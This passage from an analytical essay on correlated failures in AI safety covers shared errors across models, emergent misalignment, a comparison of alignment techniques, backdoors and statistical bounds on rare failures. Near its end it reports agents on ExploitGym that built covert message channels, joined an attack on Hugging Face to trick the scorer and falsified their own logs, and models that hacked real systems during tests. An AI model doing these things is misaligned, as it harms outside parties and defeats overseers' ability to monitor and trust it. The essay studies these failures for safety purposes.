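*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), a smaller audit with less certain results, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. The chance rates in the table account for each model's tendency to pick particular option letters.

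| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 questions | 67% | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 questions | 71% | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 questions | 50% | 27% | 0.07 |

The result for Opus 4.7 is not statistically significant at the 0.05 level, but with only 12 questions, it doesn't show that Opus and GPT-4.1 fail independently either. The three comparisons reuse the same GPT-4.1 answers, so they are not separate confirmations. Ding also notes that a few questions seem ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, which would make correct models appear to share a mistake.

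Many answers drawn from one model can also share the same error. In Ding's main experiment, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 40 of 50 attempts on most of the science questions, and 48% of these consistent answers were wrong.

### Looking for models that fail differently

A developer who wants a second model as a safeguard would like to know in advance which pairs share the fewest errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from ordinary text. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could compress two models' responses together. If C is the length after compression, the distance between texts x and y is

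(C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (larger of C(x) and C(y))

The distance is small when the two texts share many patterns, because the second then adds little to the compressed length. Tieman and Markou also measured the distance between scrambled versions of the same responses, and used it to remove the part of each distance that came from character frequencies, leaving the part that depended on character order.

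Tieman and Markou then compared these distances with the wrong answers that the 703 pairs of models shared on ten benchmarks, after correcting for chance. More distant pairs shared fewer errors. After controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning, they found an average rank correlation of −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but its interval excluded zero on only four.

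A correlation of this size accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in ranks, so it predicts little about any particular pair of models. The measure of shared errors fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant. Zero would mean no more shared errors than expected by chance, so even very different models shared more errors than that.

The result also depends on the scrambling step. Without it, more distant pairs shared slightly more errors. Tieman and Markou did not test whether distant models perform better as a group, so their measure is best used to choose candidates for direct testing.

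### Many kinds of misconduct from one kind of training

A shared cause can also arise inside a single model. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a language model on the narrow task of writing insecure code can make it behave badly in many unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Dung and Mai note that it occurred in models that had already undergone standard alignment training. Wang and colleagues later attributed the effect to internal representations associated with "evil" personas, which models learn from their original training text.

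If one internal representation influences insecure code, deception and dangerous advice, extra training can make all three more likely at once, even if earlier tests found each of them rare. These failures look unrelated, and a developer might list them as three separate events.

Here the randomness comes from the training run. Suppose, for illustration, that one training run in a hundred activates such a persona, which raises the chance of each kind of misconduct from 0.001 to 0.5 per answer. Averaged over training runs, the probabilities are the same as for the three safeguards, but users of an affected model face the higher rate in every answer.

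The developer therefore has to repair the model rather than individual answers. The developer can treat "this model has the persona" as a failure event and test for it before release. Any of the three kinds of misconduct is evidence of the persona. In the example, ten test prompts about one kind would produce at least one bad answer in 99.9% of affected models and 1% of the others. Such a result would raise the probability that the model is affected from 1% to about 50%. The developer would then have good reason to test for the other two kinds as well, even though the extra training had nothing to do with them.

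### Seven alignment techniques

Dung and Mai ask whether the main proposals for making AI systems safe would fail under the same conditions. They consider seven techniques:

- **RLHF** (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs.
- **RLAIF** uses ratings from another AI, which follows written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong** training uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
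- **Debate** has two AIs argue before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds and changes the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined results.

Each column of the table is a condition that could make a technique fail: developers won't make the sacrifices it requires; capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly; models pretend to be aligned from early in training; AIs collude; something triggers emergent misalignment; judging work is not much easier than doing it; and good behaviour in training generalises dangerously to new situations.

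| | Cost | Capability | Pretence | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | safe | fails | fails | safe | fails | fails | fails |
| RLAIF | safe | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak-to-strong | safe | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Debate | unclear | fails | safe | fails | fails | fails | fails |
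| Representation engineering | safe | safe | fails | safe | safe | safe | fails |
| Scientist AI | fails | unclear | safe | unclear | safe | safe | safe |
| Iterated amplification | fails | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | fails |

"Fails" means the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, and "safe" means Dung and Mai do not expect the condition to make it fail.

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are easy to add to current models, but five conditions make all three fail. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition that makes both fail.

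We can see how much this matters by assigning made-up probabilities. Suppose each condition arises with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and a technique fails whenever a condition marked "fails" arises. If we ignore the unclear entries, the results are:

| Techniques used together | All fail, if we multiply their failure rates | All fail, given the shared conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong | 9% | 41% |
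| Debate and representation engineering | 8% | 13% |

The three cheap techniques together fail as often as RLHF alone, because every condition that makes RLHF fail also makes the other two fail. Multiplying the individual failure rates ignores this overlap, so the two combinations look about equally good.

An experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), cited by Dung and Mai, provides some direct evidence that layers of training can fail together. The models in the experiment had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour, and adversarial training together failed to remove it.

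### How far to trust the table

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and three entries in their table conflict with their own explanations. They write that the AIs in iterated amplification might deceive people or collude, but mark both conditions as safe. If we count both, the technique has four weaknesses instead of two, and it no longer looks like one of the most robust options. They also conclude that capability growth is a failure condition for Scientist AI, but mark it as unclear.

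Dung and Mai's reason for marking RLHF "safe" under collusion is also weak. They argue that the training signal comes directly from people, so there is no second AI to collude with. But as they describe earlier, RLHF normally uses a reward model, which learns from people's ratings and then scores outputs in their place. Collusion with a reward model may be unlikely, but the argument doesn't rule it out.

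The burden of proof also shifts between entries. Debate counts as vulnerable to emergent misalignment because there is no compelling reason to think debate would prevent it, while Scientist AI counts as safe because there is no particular reason to think the problem would carry over to such a different system. Nobody had tested either claim, so "unclear" would fit both.

The most serious difficulty is that the conditions may share causes. An AI that pretends to be aligned has a motive to collude with other AIs that do the same. In the calculation above, debate protected against pretence when representation engineering failed. If pretence always led to collusion, debate would fail in those cases too, and the chance that both techniques fail would rise from 13% to 19%, the failure rate of representation engineering alone. Consensus sampling has a similar weakness, because its guarantee holds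 only if enough of the models are safe on the same prompt.

Dung and Mai's practical advice largely holds despite these objections. They argue that a technique that fails in different ways from the others can deserve priority even if it fails more often, and the example of the crude fourth safeguard shows why. Their judgement of which techniques qualify is doubtful, and only experiments can settle it.

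For software, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends checks that don't rely on a learned model, such as programs that analyse code by fixed rules and mathematical proofs that code meets its specification. Such checks can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, a proof could have exposed the mistake about circles, because the specification clearly requires a test of whether the points fit inside a circle. But some programs gave different results from the reference program because the specification didn't define how to compare angles that were almost equal to a limit. A proof can't show which reading the specification's authors intended.

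## Estimating the probabilities and testing the independence

To apply the local lemma to a real system, we need an upper bound on the probability of each failure event and a valid dependency graph. Tests can establish the bounds with reasonable effort unless the bounds are extremely small, but they can almost never show that a dependency graph is valid.

### The rule of three

Suppose a failure event has probability p and we run n independent tests. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

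p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because ln 20 is about 3. If the true failure rate were 3/n or higher, we would see n clean tests at most about 5% of the time. So n clean tests put the rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, 300 clean tests put it below 1%.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which also works when some tests fail. At 95% confidence, the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its upper limit on the failure probability after n tests with no failures is about 3.7/n.

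For degree 20, the local lemma requires each event's probability to be below about 0.0175. Testing each event 170 times is enough to check this, even for a list of 10,000 events, as long as no event occurs in any of its tests. If at least one event had a probability of 0.0175 or more, the chance of that event never occurring in its 170 tests would be at most 5%.

An event with a rate close to the limit will often fail such a strict test. If its true rate is 0.01, it gets through 170 trials without a failure only 18% of the time. A longer test can allow some failures. Up to 25 failures in 2,000 trials still put the rate below 0.0175, and an event with a true rate of 0.01 passes that test about 89% of the time.

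These counts matter when we test events separately, for instance because different teams build different parts of the system. If we can instead check each whole run for every event, one clean run is enough to prove that a clean output exists.

### One limit for all failures

A developer who wants to deploy a system needs to know how often it fails. Suppose at most one run in 1,000 may contain any failure. If we check every run for all the events, about 3,000 runs without a failure are enough. We don't need to know how the events depend on each other, because we count runs with at least one failure, however many failures each contains. But the runs must be independent and come from the same distribution as real use, and the checker must recognise every failure.

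The alternative is to split the limit among the events and add up the results with the union bound. With 1,000 events, each gets a limit of one in a million.

| Goal | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| Each event rare enough for the local lemma, d = 20 | 170 per event |
| Any failure in at most 0.1% of runs, every run checked for all events | 3,000 in total |
| The same limit split over 1,000 events, tested separately | 3 million per event |

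The last row comes to 3 billion tests. Checking complete runs for everything is far cheaper whenever it is possible.

We can also put a limit on the rate of kinds of failure that nobody has listed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They assumed that at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour existed and that their automated audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample. If we expect a kind to appear 20 times, the probability that it appears fewer than ten times is 0.5%. By the union bound, the chance of missing at least one of ten such kinds is at most 5%. The sample contained about 700,000 items of real use, so the limit on the rate of each new kind was 20/700,000, or about 0.003%.

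The audit found no new kind of failure. The weight of this result depends on how well the audit works, and the evidence for that is one earlier case. The audit would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. That behaviour was fairly common, and the audit might miss a subtler one.

### Why independence is harder to test

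In a dependency graph, each event must be independent of every combination of its non-neighbours, which is hard to test because rare events seldom happen together. Two independent events with probability 0.01 each should coincide on average once in 10,000 runs. If they actually coincide twice as often, we need about 90,000 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each event has probability 0.001, we need about 9 million runs.

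We would have to repeat this for every unlinked pair. A list of 10,000 events with degree 20 has almost 50 million of them, and at a 5% false alarm rate we would flag about 2.5 million even if every pair were independent. Passing all the pairwise tests would still not be enough, as the coin examples showed.

Harvey and Vondrák's weaker condition isn't much easier to test, because its bound has to hold whichever non-neighbours we rule out. Testing it with all 9,979 ruled out would require runs in which none of them happened. If they are independent and each has probability 0.01, such a run has probability 3 × 10^(−44). With 100 events of probability 0.001, about 90% of runs would qualify, but the union bound is already enough to show that all 100 can be avoided at once.

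The argument for independence has to be based on how the system works. If a program writes each section in a separate call, with fresh random numbers and no shared text, a reviewer can confirm this in the code. The reviewer can then run tests to look for evidence against the argument.

A cheap test is to count the failures in each run. Unlinked events have no correlation, so they add nothing to the variance of the count beyond their own variances, and each linked pair can add only a limited amount. For n events with probability p and degree d,

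variance of the number of failures ≤ n × p × (1 − p) × (d + 1)

For 10,000 events with p = 0.01 and d = 20, the standard deviation of the number of failures is at most about 46. If a hidden condition in one run in 100 raises every event's probability to 0.5, while the overall rate stays at 0.01, the standard deviation is about 490. A single affected run, with about 5,000 failures, would expose the problem, and 300 runs include at least one with probability 95%. But a condition present in one run in 100,000 would probably go undetected, so a small variance never proves that the graph is right.

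### Inputs that cause most of the failures

Separate calls with fresh randomness can still fail together if they receive similar inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned school mathematics problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and made about 100,000 versions of each. The failures were concentrated on very few values. On one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b-low, a small OpenAI model set to reason briefly, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. In one example, the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In two other cases, with different models and templates, a single value accounted for 86% and 81% of the failures.

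The failures became more concentrated when Kim and colleagues took a majority vote over several answers. Voting removed occasional mistakes and left those the model made repeatedly. If two sections of a report both need to calculate two sevenths of a quantity, writing them in separate calls won't make their errors independent.

This also affects the rule of three, because a test set without the fraction 2/7 would miss about four fifths of the failures on that template, even if each test problem were run many times.

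### Failures too rare to wait for

Ordinary testing takes many runs when the limit is very small. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of 0.00001 with a standard error of a tenth of that takes about 10 million runs. They reduce the number by sampling problems on which the model is more likely to fail more often, then correcting for the uneven sampling. In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. But the method needs some observed failures to identify which problems to sample more often, and they left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to study.

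The correction is called importance sampling. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and an altered version of it does so once in ten. If each harmful answer is 100,000 times as likely under the altered model, we count it as 1/100,000 of a failure. With 500 samples we expect 50 harmful answers, and the estimate is

50 × (1/100,000) / 500 = 1/1,000,000

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made the altered versions by adding a vector to the model's internal activity that pushes it towards harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights and a model to judge the answers, and the researchers note that such judges make mistakes. They tested the method on fairly small models that don't reason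 before answering.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training the altered model's weights. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−7), their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. The estimates were still rough. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10^(−7) were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average over the events.

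Importance sampling of any kind can underestimate the probability of a failure even when the estimate looks stable. This can happen when the failure has several possible causes and the altered model almost never produces one of them, so the samples usually leave it out. For a safety decision, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate, and none of these methods gives a guaranteed upper limit on the probability.

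### A guaranteed lower bound

Nazeri and colleagues do give a guarantee, but it is a lower bound on the probability of harm. They treat the possible answers to one fixed prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of reaching a branch is the product of the probabilities of the tokens leading to it, which their program can read from the model. The program searches the branches that seem most likely to become harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Since the total leaves out any harmful answers the search misses, it can't exceed the true probability of harm, however badly the search performs.

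For one dangerous request to Llama 3.2 3B, the program generated 1,000 tokens and proved that the probability of harm was at least 4 × 10^(−7). Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answer, and the Clopper–Pearson upper limit was about 0.05. The true value could lie anywhere between these two limits, which are five orders of magnitude apart.

A lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous for some purpose but never that it is safe enough. The experiments also used a crude definition of harm, counting an answer as harmful if it contained certain words. The method assumes that a harmful answer remains harmful whatever follows. This is true of an answer that leaks a password, but not of one that is harmful only because it lacks a sentence the model could still add.

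### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Another approach is to measure the risk of a small number of queries and extrapolate to a large number. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be positive even if no answer in the test showed the behaviour. Let Q(n) be the threshold such that only one query in n has a higher elicitation probability. The paper reports that −ln Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n, which extreme value theory predicts under fairly general conditions.

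For example, suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities above 10^(−6) and the top 0.1% above 10^(−4). Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when n increases tenfold. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 0.002, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 0.017.

Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten riskiest queries in the test. They tried it on Claude models from 2024, with requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, about a third of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

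A fit to ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. It also can't account for a kind of query that is absent from the test and behaves differently from the rest. The accuracy and the share of underestimates come from simulated deployments of at most 90,000 queries, far fewer than the billions that popular services receive.

### Controlling several risks at once

We can also use test data to choose a setting, such as how strict a checker should be. Conformal methods do this with a guarantee that holds for any model. They assume that the calibration examples and the next real example are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely.

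Suppose a checker scores each answer and the system abstains when the score is below a threshold. Raising the threshold can only remove failures. Conformal risk control, developed by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

(failures among n calibration examples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, it allows nine failures. The extra 1 is included in case the next example is a failure.

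To control several risks, we can find a threshold for each and use the highest. Every limit then holds, because raising the threshold never increases any of the risks. By the union bound, the chance of any failure is at most the sum of the limits. It is usually better to count an example as failed if it contains any failure, and set a single limit on the chance of a failed example.

A limit of 0.001 needs only 999 clean examples, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. But the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a developer with an unlucky set could have a system that fails more often than the limit.

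Some risks move in opposite directions, such as letting dangerous answers through and blocking harmless ones. Learn then Test, another method from Angelopoulos and colleagues, handles such risks but requires independent calibration examples from the deployment distribution. For each setting, we test every risk against its limit and accept the setting only if all the tests pass. If a risk is actually above its limit, its test passes at most 5% of the time, so adding risks doesn't require stricter tests, however the risks depend on each other. Trying more settings does require stricter tests, and therefore more examples. With ten settings and a limit of 1% on each risk, a setting with no failures needs about 530 examples to pass instead of 300.

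There may be no setting that meets every limit, in which case the method returns none.

### When the inputs change

Everything so far relies on test inputs that resemble real ones. How much does a difference matter? If no input is more than w times as common in deployment as in the tests, then

failure rate in deployment ≤ w × failure rate in tests

because each input's contribution to the failure rate grows by at most a factor of w. A limit of 0.001 becomes 0.005 if w is 5. If some real inputs never appear in the tests at all, there is no finite w and no bound.

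Williams and colleagues tested how accurately they could predict GPT-5.4's rate of misbehavior before its release by taking real ChatGPT conversations with earlier models and having GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, but calculator hacking was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 instead of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with the same conversations and a perfect copy of the real software environment, so the conversations were not the main problem. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would also be absent from a sample of a million about 90% of the time.

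A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. The replies to real conversations were much harder to distinguish from actual use. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, clean results put an upper limit on its failure rate in tests but not in real use.

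For a closed model, even choosing a distribution to sample from can be difficult. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts by turning random numbers into sequences of tokens. They then estimate how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive answers by multiplying the chances of passing from each level of severity to the next. The method takes as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although they tested these two models only for long answers. The estimates changed substantially with the way the prompts were generated, and Eshra and colleagues say the estimates should not be read as rates in deployment.

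### Users who look for failures

An attacker can make a rare input common. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 always causes a failure. A test of 3,000 random prompts will miss it 97% of the time, but an attacker who discovers it can send it every time.

Such prompts may be easy to find. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 10^(−7) with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst rewording. An attacker can also repeat the same prompt. When this model always picked the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it instead sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

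The forecasts by Jones and colleagues don't cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Exchangeability also fails if people choose later prompts because earlier ones succeeded. Fresh tests of known attacks help, but they estimate the success rate of those attacks, and the next attack may be different. The bound for VALID, the method for keeping a chatbot on one subject, avoids this problem because it holds for every prompt, but it covers only one exact wording of the answer at a time.

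### A bound for each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating the risk of each action just before an agent takes it. The proposal is theoretical, and nobody yet knows how to implement it for a powerful system.

The system considers many theories of how the world works. Each theory gives a probability of harm for any proposed action and has a weight that rises when the theory predicts the observations well. The true theory is unknown, so the system relies on a cautious theory that is still plausible. If the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, this works once there are enough of them, but the result doesn't specify how many.

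A more general version allows the observations to depend on each other and to change over time. It keeps every theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all the more likely ones. If α is below δ times the true theory's initial weight, the true theory stays in this group at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. While it does, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability that any theory in the group predicts.

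Suppose three theories started with equal weights:

| Theory | Current weight | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.001 |
| B | 27% | 0.02 |
| C | 3% | 0.3 |

With α = 0.02, all three remain and the bound is 0.3. With α = 0.05, C drops out and the bound falls to 0.02, but the guaranteed confidence falls from about 94% to 85%.

The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list from the start. A longer list is likely to give the true theory a smaller initial weight, and the method then has to be more cautious. Bengio and colleagues tried the method on a toy problem in which an agent chose among ten actions and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. The method blocked almost every action when α was small. When α was large, explosions were frequent, and the method usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true chance of causing one was 50%.

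Bengio and colleagues list six open problems. They don't know how to limit the downsides of excessive caution, calculate the weights efficiently, or find the cautious theory fast enough. A complete theory of the world would be too large to handle, so they would need bounds that work with partial theories. Someone would also have to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event with a probability. Finally, a neural network would probably estimate all these quantities, and an agent might learn to exploit its errors when proposing actions.

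## Which real failures meet the assumptions

Suppose a developer claims that a system avoids every failure on a list because it redraws the faulty parts of each output before anyone uses it. The claim depends on six premises:

1. The developer can list the failures, and a checker recognises each of them.
2. Independent random choices determine the output, and the system can redraw the choices behind one failure while keeping the rest.
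3. Each failure is rare.
4. Each failure depends on only a few others.
5. Nothing takes effect until the redrawing has finished.
6. The failure rates from testing also hold in real use.

If all six assumptions hold, the system returns an output with none of the listed failures, and the developer can predict roughly how many redraws this takes. The checker rules out the listed failures in the returned output, and the delay before anything takes effect keeps discarded attempts from doing harm. The other assumptions ensure that the search ends quickly.

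Rejecting whole outputs requires fewer of these assumptions. The system never has to redraw just one part, and the failures can depend on each other in any way. Individual failures don't have to be rare, as long as clean outputs are common enough. If half of all outputs contain ten failures each and the other half contain none, the system needs two draws on average to get a clean one.

But rejection still needs the checker and the wait. If the checker makes mistakes, rejection also needs test conditions that match real use, because a change in the prompts can make most of the accepted answers unsafe, as the attacker's prompt did in the earlier example. With a checker that never makes mistakes, a change in conditions can only make the system slower or make it abstain more often.

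### Schedules and other outputs with formal rules

Suppose a hospital group assigns 16,000 staff to three shifts. It has 5,000 lists, each naming 16 people who can do a particular job, such as running a dialysis machine, and nobody is on more than five lists. Every shift must include someone from every list. A program starts by putting each person on a random shift.

A failure occurs when some shift has nobody from a given list. The chance that one particular shift has nobody is (2/3)^16, so by the union bound over the three shifts, each failure has probability at most

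3 × (2/3)^16 ≈ 0.00457

Two lists are neighbours if they share a person. Each of the 16 people on a list is on at most four others, so d is at most 64, and

e × 0.00457 × 65 ≈ 0.81

This is below 1, so a valid rota exists. The first draw breaks the rule for about 23 lists on average. The Moser–Tardos algorithm then needs at most about 37 redraws on average, each changing the shifts of 16 people. If the program instead drew a whole new rota after each failed attempt, and the failures were independent, it would need about 9 billion rotas.

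All six premises hold for the rota. A program can check each list exactly, each person's shift is a separate random choice, and nobody sees the rota until it is finished. The failure rates are calculated, so they don't depend on test conditions. NELSON, the learned generator that repaired delivery routes, also works with exact rules and separate choices.

One extra rule can break the premise that each failure depends on few others. Suppose each shift must also have at least 5,000 people. A random rota breaks this rule only about three times in 100 million, but the rule depends on everyone's shift, so its failure is a neighbour of all 5,000 lists. If every list has 64 neighbours, the general form of the lemma would require the probability of this failure to be below about 10^(−16). In practice, the program could check the totals at the end and start again if they were wrong. It would probably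 almost never have to, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

The program also enforces only the rules it has. If a staff list still includes someone who left last month, the rota can pass every check and leave a shift with nobody who can run the machine. A language model might help turn staff requests into rules, but if it misread a request, the program would enforce the mistake. If a language model instead wrote the rota line by line, the program could no longer redraw one person's shift separately.

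### Harmful text

The applications in Sason's survey also have exact rules. They include satisfying logical formulas, colouring graphs and finding network routes that share no links. One arXiv search found no application of the local lemma to the safety failures of a deployed language model, but it could have missed one.

*Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) was the only paper in that search to connect the lemma with language models. It is a benchmark in which models prove theorems from a textbook on randomised algorithms. In proving the symmetric form of the lemma, a Claude model links two events only if that pair is dependent. The example with two coins showed that this doesn't always give a valid dependency graph.

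Harmful text meets few of the assumptions behind partial redrawing. The model's later words depend on its earlier ones, and a prompt that gets around its safety training can make many kinds of harm more likely at once. Rejecting whole answers avoids both problems and is close to what developers already do. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) describes safety mechanisms that either refuse to answer or let the model write new answers until one is safe.

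How accurately a checker can detect unsafe answers depends on the kind of harm. The paper counts toxic language, disclosures of private information and defamatory deepfakes as unsafe. A program can search an answer for passwords from a known list almost without error. Whether a remark is toxic may depend on who said it and why, so a checker for toxic language will make some mistakes.

Unsafe answers are also rare for some prompts and common for others. The paper therefore tries to predict, for each prompt, how many answers a model can give before the first unsafe one. If each answer is independently unsafe with probability 0.0001, a limit of 100 answers leaves a 1% chance of at least one unsafe answer. With a probability of 0.01, that chance rises to 63%. A developer could use the prediction to set stricter limits or stronger checks for riskier prompts.

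Many tests end before an unsafe answer appears. After 2,000 safe answers to a prompt, we know only that the first unsafe one comes later, and it could be the next answer or several million answers away. The paper's goal is therefore a reliable lower bound on how many answers it takes to get an unsafe one, rather than an exact prediction. The bound is calibrated on a sample of prompts, but an attacker can look for prompts unlike any in the sample.

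A chat service can check text before it takes effect, but waiting for the check makes the service slower. Chat services usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, so by the time a checker has read and rejected the whole answer, the user has read most of it. If a model writes 40 words a second, holding back a 400-word answer until it is complete delays it by ten seconds. Checking and releasing 40 words at a time cuts the wait to about one second, but some answers become harmful only when a later passage completes an earlier one, which the user has already seen.

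### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from each other, so a developer who drew a dependency graph from the design would have put no links between failures in different runs.

But the agents all installed software from the same server, and some found they could use it to leave messages for each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

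The failure event for each of the 1,200 agents is that it joins the attack. Any agent could influence any other through the messages, so we have to link every pair, and d is 1,199. The symmetric form of the lemma then requires each agent's probability of joining to be below about 0.0003, but 58% of the agents joined. Among the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined.

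In their written reasoning, the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. According to METR, they joined mainly to help the group find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. One especially influential agent sent about 10% of all the work assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, either directly or through others.

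Blocking the messages would have removed these links, but the agents also shared a cause of failure. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that some of those 198 may have been impossible. They made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Even perfectly isolated agents might have turned to cheating because of these tasks, though METR thinks they probably could not have achieved as much alone.

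Restarting didn't produce independent runs either. Resetting an agent's environment returned its memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the server. OpenAI shut down the compromised server on July 5 and resumed testing on July 7, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages. On July 19, agents based on a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain control of the server. Independent runs would have required removing everything the discarded runs had left on the server.

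It would also have needed a model that hadn't learned from them. OpenAI found that agents had used improvised message channels during training, and that training had reinforced this.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on records that OpenAI supplied. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. They also found that about 7% of the agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, in what looked like small tests.

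This matters for the premise about the checker because a checker that reads such records could miss failures. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two reports refer to different logs.

### Four developers with the same contractor

Irregular is a company that tests AI models for several developers, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. In 2026, models from four developers broke into real systems during its tests. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, describes the disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* adds Google's:

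| Developer | Disclosed | What its models broke into |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 30 | Systems of three organisations |
| OpenAI | August 4 | A real website with the same name as a fictional target |
| Meta | August 5 | An outside company's service |
| Google | By September 18 | Systems of three companies |

OpenAI's case is separate from the attack on Hugging Face. In August, Irregular said that Meta's breach came from the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, according to *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026). Irregular later said the same about all four developers. If Irregular is right, the four announced failures were not independent, even though the companies trained their models separately.

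*Addressing Recent Incidents*, the contractor Irregular's own account, explains that the models had internet access by mistake and that a company name invented for one test belonged to a real website. It reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

Rare failures can still be strongly linked. Suppose each developer runs 20,000 simulations, and a model with accidental internet access breaks into a real system in one of every 20,000 simulations on average. A developer whose tests accidentally give the model internet access then has a 63% chance of at least one break-in.

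If each of the four developers had its own contractor, and each contractor had a 5% chance of making this mistake, all four developers would have a break-in about once in a million cases. If they shared one contractor, this would happen about once in 125 cases.

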